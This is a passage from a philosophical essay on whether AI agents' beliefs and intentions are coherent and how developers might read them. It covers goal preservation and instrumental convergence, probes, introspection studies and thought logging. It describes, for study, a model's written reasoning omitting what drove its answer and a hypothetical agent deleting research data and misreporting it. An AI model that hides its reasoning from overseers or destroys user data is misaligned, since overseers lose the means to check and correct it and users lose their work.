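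For example, suppose Marian's goal is to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will wake up on the second without the goal. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she leaves the wall half-finished, but she no longer has the goal, so she isn't neglecting the means to any goal she has. It seems she was never irrational.

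Critics reply that she was irrational on the first day, when she still had the goal and knew that the wall wouldn't be blue unless she pressed the button. Southan and colleagues answer that a goal is a special kind of means to its own achievement. On their view, you may set yourself up to fail at a goal that you won't have when the failure comes, because you never fail at a goal while you have it.

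This answer doesn't seem to work, since an agent can be means-end incoherent without failing to achieve its end. If a man intends to catch a train and believes that he must set off now to catch it, but doesn't intend to set off, he is already incoherent. That is true even if the train is late and he catches it. Marian intends that the wall be blue and believes that it will be only if she now intends to press the button, but she doesn't intend to press it, so she is means-end incoherent by the usual definition.

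The answer works better for a different kind of goal. If you plan to eat at eight because you expect to be hungry, you don't need to make sure you stay hungry until then. Likewise, if Marian's goal is only to paint the wall for as long as she feels like it, pressing the button isn't a means to that goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that arguments like Bostrom's influential one for instrumental convergence require an account of what it is to promote a goal. Marian's case requires one too. Pressing the button makes a blue wall more likely, but whether it promotes her goal depends on exactly what the goal is.

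Southan and colleagues have a stronger case if means-end coherence has wide scope. Marian could then become coherent on the first day either by pressing the button or by giving up the goal, so coherence wouldn't require her to keep it. Still, as long as she wants the wall to be blue, that goal gives her a motive to press the button and no motive to give up the goal. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually helps an agent to achieve it. Agents might therefore tend to keep their goals even if rationality doesn't require them to.

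### How strong the tendency is

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks how likely an agent is to keep its desires if we know nothing about what they are. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives each possible outcome a random number for how much she wants it, chosen independently of the others.

Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change them, in which case she will choose *a*. The possible outcomes are keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If she keeps her desires, she will get whichever of the first two she likes better, so she will change them only if she likes the third best. If the values she assigns to the outcomes come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, and the probability that she keeps her desires is 2/3. With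 ten prizes instead of two, it would be 10/11.

This tendency has many exceptions. In a third of cases, Sia would rather change. Gallow also describes a version of Sia for whom the best means to her goal is to change it. She wants only to press the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing it makes her want only to press the right-hand one, and pressing the right-hand one changes her back.

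Gallow's result doesn't refute Southan and colleagues, because he assumes that Sia judges every outcome by the desires she has now, including outcomes in which she no longer has them. Marian's critics assume the same about Marian. On that assumption, an agent is irrational at the time of the choice if it gives up its desires when keeping them has the higher expected utility. Gallow's calculation adds an estimate of how often this happens, at least in simple decisions. He can't say how often a real agent would face such decisions.

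Random desires may also tell us little about real systems. In response to a similar argument by Turner and colleagues, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that knowing what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values tells us little about how that agent will behave. The objection seems to apply to Gallow too, since an AI system gets its goals from training, not at random. Gallow thinks it fair to expect that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task, but he sets the point aside. Even assuming random desires, he finds at best weak support for the view that superintelligent AI would probably lead to catastrophe.

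Whether a trained agent gives anything up by stopping when asked depends on the kind of goal training has produced. Suppose the user tells the disk-space agent, halfway through, to forget about the extra space. If its goal is for the disk to have 50 gigabytes free, and it can still achieve that, it would serve the goal better by carrying on. If its goal is to free space for as long as the user wants it to, it can stop without giving up anything. Both policies could be coherent, and both would have earned the same reward in training if no user had ever interrupted.

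## What follows when developers cannot read a system's beliefs

Training could have given the disk-space agent either of two goals, and its developers can't tell which by checking what they rewarded. They have to examine its internal states, ask it, or infer the goal from its behavior, and the same is true of its beliefs. No one can tell whether a system's attitudes are coherent without first finding out what they are.

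### What may be hidden

Developers can record every number that a neural network computes without knowing what the numbers represent. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that finding out which concepts are active isn't enough. A system using the concepts of killing and humans might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a developer who knows the whole content may not know the system's attitude to it. For example, a state with the content that a war has broken out could be a belief or a goal.

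The state could also be a supposition, which a system makes only to see what would follow. The disk-space agent might have one state that represents the folder as holding only temporary files and another that represents it as holding research data. The agent is incoherent if both are beliefs, but it is planning carefully if it is only supposing that the folder holds research data to work out the consequences of a mistake. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish beliefs from imaginings by their standard of correctness, but nobody can tell from a pattern of activity which standard applies.

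Developers may also not know whether a state belongs to the model's usual assistant persona or to a character it is playing, such as an Aristotle who says the Sun orbits the Earth.

Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a system that would list another system's attitudes as they arise. For the disk-space agent, part of the log might read:

- Goal: free 50 gigabytes.
- Judgement (credence 0.97): the folder holds only temporary files.
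- Judgement: I ought to delete the folder.
- Intention: delete the folder.

With a complete and accurate log, a developer could check line by line whether a system meets the coherence requirements. In early 2025, Chalmers knew of no broad and reliable way to produce such a log.

### Two explanations of an incoherent report

Without a log, researchers usually estimate a model's credences from its outputs. If the estimates break the probability axioms, either the credences are incoherent or the estimates don't reflect them. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) state both possibilities in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, and their results illustrate how hard it is to tell which is correct.

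Researchers gave a Qwen model questions that take two steps to answer, such as "Where was the director of *The Piano* born?", and then the second step alone, "Where was Jane Campion born?" They reasoned that the model should be at least as confident about the single-step question, since it is easier. They sampled 16 answers to each question and treated the share that agreed as the model's confidence. By this measure, the model was more confident about the two-step question 31% of the time.

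Matta and colleagues attribute the violations to the model. But by their own rule, one can attribute a violation to a model's beliefs only if the measure passes separate tests, such as giving the same result when someone rewords the question. Rewording shifted this measure by 0.163 on average, and taking more samples didn't remove the sensitivity, so chance variation can't explain it. The spread of a model's answers may still be a poor guide to its credences.

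Another problem with the test is that a model can be more confident about the two-step question without being incoherent. It might wrongly think that Peter Jackson directed *The Piano*, be sure where he was born, and be unsure where Campion was born.

When the researchers instead asked the model to state how likely its answer was to be correct, it broke the rule about easier questions only 4.9% of the time, mainly because the probability it gave was nearly always close to 1. Its stated probabilities for all the different answers it had given to a question should add up to 1, but on average the total was off by about 5.

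### Whether to raise the alarm

Actions are no easier to interpret, because they depend on what a system cares about as well as what it believes. Suppose a system monitors a chemical plant and doesn't raise an alarm about a possible leak. It might think a leak unlikely, or think one likely but care more about avoiding false alarms. The expected loss from each option is the loss if that option is an error, multiplied by the system's credence that it is one.

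| | Low credence | High credence |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that there is a leak | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Cost of missing a leak | 2 | 1 |
| Cost of a false alarm | 1 | 2 |
| Expected cost of declining | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Expected cost of raising the alarm | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 |

Declining is cheaper in both columns, so it is coherent on either reading. In general, a system that minimises expected cost should raise the alarm when its credence exceeds

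1 / (*r* + 1),

where *r* is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. The threshold is 1/3 in the low-credence column and 2/3 in the high-credence column.

Now the operators tell the system that the two errors are equally bad, with a loss of 1 each, which makes the threshold 1/2. With a credence of 0.3, declining has an expected loss of 0.3 and raising the alarm 0.7, so the system should still decline. With a credence of 0.6, the expected losses are 0.6 and 0.4, so coherence requires it to raise the alarm. If it declines, an observer who thinks its credence is 0.6 will call it incoherent, and one who thinks its credence is 0.3 won't. The system might also have a credence of 0.6 and be coherent, but not have adopted the losses it was given.

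Smolin and Wilder told models that a miss was 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The thresholds should then be 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Among three models whose thresholds they plotted, the most capable, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to these figures, so telling a system how bad each error is may work fairly well for strong models. But they measured the thresholds on a scale tied to the probabilities that the models reported.

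### Assigning beliefs by assuming coherence

If the alarm system raises an alarm once false alarms and missed alarms are equally bad, the natural inference is that its credence is above 0.5, but this assumes that the system is coherent. Interpretationism, developed by Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett, makes this kind of assumption part of what belief is. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if they make good enough sense of what it does. Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what he believes, wants and means, while Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour to go on.

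Tests of coherence can become circular if a developer picks whatever credence and costs make the system's silence rational, then treats the result as evidence that the system is coherent. Goldstein explains that, on the most radical version of interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires only if its behaviour satisfies all the axioms of decision theory. No system could then have incoherent credences, because one that broke the axioms would have no credences at all. Some philosophers draw a more general sceptical conclusion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls impossibilist. They argue that a genuine requirement must be possible to violate, so if the supposed requirements of coherence are impossible to violate, there are no such requirements.

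Most interpretationists assign a system the beliefs and desires that fit most of what it does, which allows for some lapses in coherence. A developer can then find a system incoherent about leaks, as long as it is coherent about most other things. But she could never find a system incoherent about everything, because she would conclude that it had no beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder avoid the circularity by testing each fitted degree of belief on answers they had held back. They also restrict how the degree of belief can affect the answers, because with enough freedom a single number could encode any behaviour. These predictions can fail, but a failure would count against several assumptions together, including the assumption that the model had adopted the stated penalties, so the double hypothesis remains.

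Interpretationism can still leave a system's beliefs hidden from developers. An interpreter of Davidson's kind could say that there was no fact about which of two readings was correct if both predicted the same behaviour in every possible situation. But the two readings of the alarm system predict different behaviour when the costs are equal. Lewis's interpreter could also look inside the system.

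### Looking inside

The most common tool for looking inside a model is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's activations, which are the numbers its units produce as they process text. Researchers give the model statements they know to be true or false, and the probe learns to tell the two apart. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

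In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of material they were trained on. But a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths and falsehoods, so it usually got them the wrong way round. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on every one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) similarly reports that a probe can fail even though the activations still carry the truth. In the paper's main test, a probe trained on more varied contexts recovered the truth perfectly.

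Negation is especially important for testing consistency. Models process text in a series of layers, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that in layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain statements get negated statements backwards. Such a probe would score both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. A developer who trusted it would conclude that the model believed a contradiction about nearly every fact it knew. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way classify both kinds of statement well, so the apparent contradictions would have come from the probe.

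Probes can help somewhat to distinguish a model's beliefs from a role it is playing. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used a scale on which the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one 1. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures such as Darwin. The fine-tuned model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but scores for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. When challenged, the model stood by those beliefs 14% of the time. They also tested a version that narrow training had made broadly malicious. Its scores for false statements about historical evils rose by 0.28, and it stood by the claims it was tested on 56% of the time.

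After a deeper kind of character training, the model defended its character's false beliefs 62% of the time and reasoned from them 70% of the time, but the probe's score for those beliefs rose by only 0.12. The model behaved as if it had come to believe them, though the probe suggested that it mostly hadn't. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may measure how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than whether the model believes it.

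A probe's reading may also differ from a model's stated confidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites Miao and Ungar's finding that the direction in a model's activations that predicts whether its answer is accurate is nearly unrelated to the direction behind its stated confidence. If the probe's reading and the stated confidence differ, it isn't obvious which, if either, is the model's credence.

Goldstein doubts that such internal states are beliefs. A belief is supposed to combine with desires to produce action, but he thinks these states produce outputs only by making some words more probable than others. Chalmers describes an experiment that partly answers him. Researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they altered the activations so that a black piece on one square read as white, the network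 made moves that suited a white piece there. This shows that the state guided play, but it doesn't establish that the network wanted to win.

Chalmers also points out that standard probes read one proposition at a time, work only if researchers already know whether it is true, and don't obviously extend to goals. So these probes are better suited to testing whether beliefs are consistent than to testing the means-end and enkratic requirements, which also concern intentions.

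### Asking the system

You can tell that you are hungry without observing your own behavior. Philosophers call this privileged access, and developers could learn a lot from a system that had it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes self-reports that only appeared to come from privileged access. Researchers asked a model to report its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. It generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting, so anyone reading the sentences could have made the same guesses.

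Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a model's description of its own state to count as introspection. The description must be accurate, it must depend on the state, that dependence must not run through the model's earlier output, and the model must represent the state as its own. To test this, Lindsey added a pattern associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best settings. Lindsey thinks the ability may grow as models improve.

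Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models may pass this test by detecting that something is odd, without detecting that someone has altered their internal states. The researchers ran a version on openly available models with an extra condition, in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. The models still often reported an injected thought.

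Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment on beliefs. Suppose a model has learned that the capital of France is Paris, and the prompt gives it evidence that the capital is Rome. An earlier study found that models could predict, better than chance, how strongly their internal states favoured the learned answer. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome". In the Llama 3 70B test, the classifier was right 50% of the time and the model 46%. In the Gemma 3 27B test, the figures were 57% and 48%. The models could therefore have made their predictions without access to their own beliefs.

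The opposite mistake is also possible. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model's intermediate layers registered an injected concept while its most likely answer was still "no", and better prompts raised its accuracy to as much as 84%. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. In one of the more favourable studies, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour.

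A system may not need to look inward to report its beliefs about the world. If someone asks whether you believe that it will rain, you usually think about the weather, not your mind. This may explain Smolin and Wilder's finding that the probability a capable model states is a good guide to its other answers.

But this method can mislead developers about the past. Suppose they ask the disk-space agent in version B what it believed when it deleted the folder. While considering the question, the agent may notice the log for the first time and answer that the folder held research data. That answer would be true of the folder and would sincerely report what the agent now believes, but it would misdescribe the state that led to the deletion. The developers might wrongly conclude that the agent had knowingly destroyed the data.

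### Written reasoning

Chalmers notes that a model's written reasoning could, at best, serve as a thought log already in plain language. He warns that such reasoning is often unfaithful, meaning it misdescribes the process that produced the answer, and is probably incomplete.

The survey describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples where the first option was always correct. The models then tended to choose the first option on new questions, but gave other justifications without mentioning the pattern. Models have improved a lot since then, so the experiment doesn't show how often current ones do this. It does show that written reasoning can be coherent and still omit the factor that changed the answer.

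In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, a model's apparent beliefs depended partly on which passage of reasoning it had written, but reasoning can influence a belief without fully recording it. If the disk-space agent writes only that a folder with this name is safe to delete, its developers can't tell whether it missed the log or read it and dismissed it.

### What the accounts require of an illegible system

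On all of the accounts, a requirement that applies to a system still applies when developers can't tell that it does. The wide-scope requirement forbids believing that you ought to do something while not intending to do it, whether or not developers can read a system's beliefs. Developers can state this requirement in advance, and even train for it, without knowing whether a particular system complies. A defender of narrow scope, by contrast, must know what the system believes to say what rationality requires of it.

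On the transparency account, developers who can't read the disk-space agent's view of its reasons can't tell whether rationality requires it to intend the deletion. They also can't remind the agent of its own judgement, as the sister of the man with toothache reminded him of his. They can only say, "If you think you ought to delete it, then intend to." It was already hard to explain, on this account, why people criticise someone who isn't there to hear it. Critics of a system whose beliefs they can't read may not even know whether its intentions clash with its judgement.

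On Schroeder's version of the subjective-reasons account, advice depends on what an agent objectively ought to do, while blame depends mostly on what it subjectively ought to do. So a developer who knows that a folder holds the only copy of some research data can tell the agent not to delete it, whatever the agent believes. If the agent deletes the files thinking they are temporary, it makes a mistake, but if it thinks they are research data and deletes them anyway, it does something much worse. Both deletions look the same from outside, so developers who cannot read the agent's beliefs will find it harder to criticize the agent than to advise it.

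### A system that cannot read itself

The system may not know what it believes either, but it may still be able to change its mind. When the disk-space agent reads the log, it can come to represent the folder as holding research data without noticing that it used to represent the folder differently. So a system without self-knowledge isn't necessarily like Setiya's ruler, who can't give up his belief. The transparency account may suit such a system well, since it doesn't require an agent to observe its own mind.

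Self-knowledge matters more when an agent's contradictory states never interact. Suppose one state represents the folder as disposable and guides the deletion, while another represents it as important and guides the agent's summary for its user. If the agent can't tell that it has both states, it is unclear whether the agent is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers use similar cases, in which people aren't in a position to know their own attitudes, as counterexamples to general requirements of coherence.

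The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio thinks that incoherence is irrational when it manifests dispositions that conflict with being good at responding to reasons. On her view, one hidden incoherence in a system that generally follows its evidence well might not be irrational. Developers might find this view easier to apply, because they can test a disposition over many cases without reading the state behind each answer.

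Worsnip judges whether two states are incoherent by what an agent would do if it knew that it had both. A system that can't have this knowledge will never be in that situation, and changing the system to give it self-knowledge might also change its beliefs. Worsnip could reply that his account concerns the nature of beliefs and intentions, so we can learn what any agent would do by studying agents that know their own minds. This reply works only if the system's states are beliefs and intentions of the same kind as theirs.

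### Whether evidence is easier to read than belief

With people, coherence is often easier to judge than responsiveness to reasons. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who intends to go to medical school and believes she must take the entrance exam, but doesn't intend to take it. You can tell she is incoherent without knowing anything about her prospects. To judge whether she should apply, you would need to know what information she has about her chances, the costs and whether she would enjoy being a doctor.

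The opposite may be true of AI agents. Developers usually can't read the disk-space agent's beliefs, but they can keep an exact copy of the text in its context. In version B, they would find the log by searching that text for the folder's name. If Kiesewetter and Lord are right about rationality, and the agent can have reasons at all, the developers could conclude that its available reasons counted against deleting the folder. They could criticise the deletion without knowing whether some internal state was a belief or a supposition, and they could advise the agent by pointing it to the log.

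The same approach helps with the alarm. If the operators have the system's sensor readings, they can ask how likely a leak was on that evidence. If a leak was 60% likely and a missed leak would be as bad as a false alarm, the system should have raised the alarm, whether its own credence was 0.3 or 0.6.

But a system has evidence beyond its context. It may have learned something relevant in training, and nobody can search its weights as they would search a document. Finding the fact in the training data wouldn't show that the system could recall it, and asking the system brings back the problems with self-reports. And if how things appear to a system is part of its evidence, as Kiesewetter holds for people, some of that evidence is as hard to read as the system's beliefs.

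Developers who have all the evidence must still judge what it supports, and they may disagree, as people do about Ravi's views on taxes. This is hardly a problem when the evidence is a folder and a plain note from the user. It could be a serious one if the system were interpreting sensor data that it understood better than its operators did.

A record of the evidence also shows only what an agent should have believed, not what it did believe. If the disk-space agent in version B leaves the folder alone, it may have read the log and changed its mind. Or it may still believe it ought to delete the folder but have failed to form the intention, in which case the data is safe only because the agent is incoherent.
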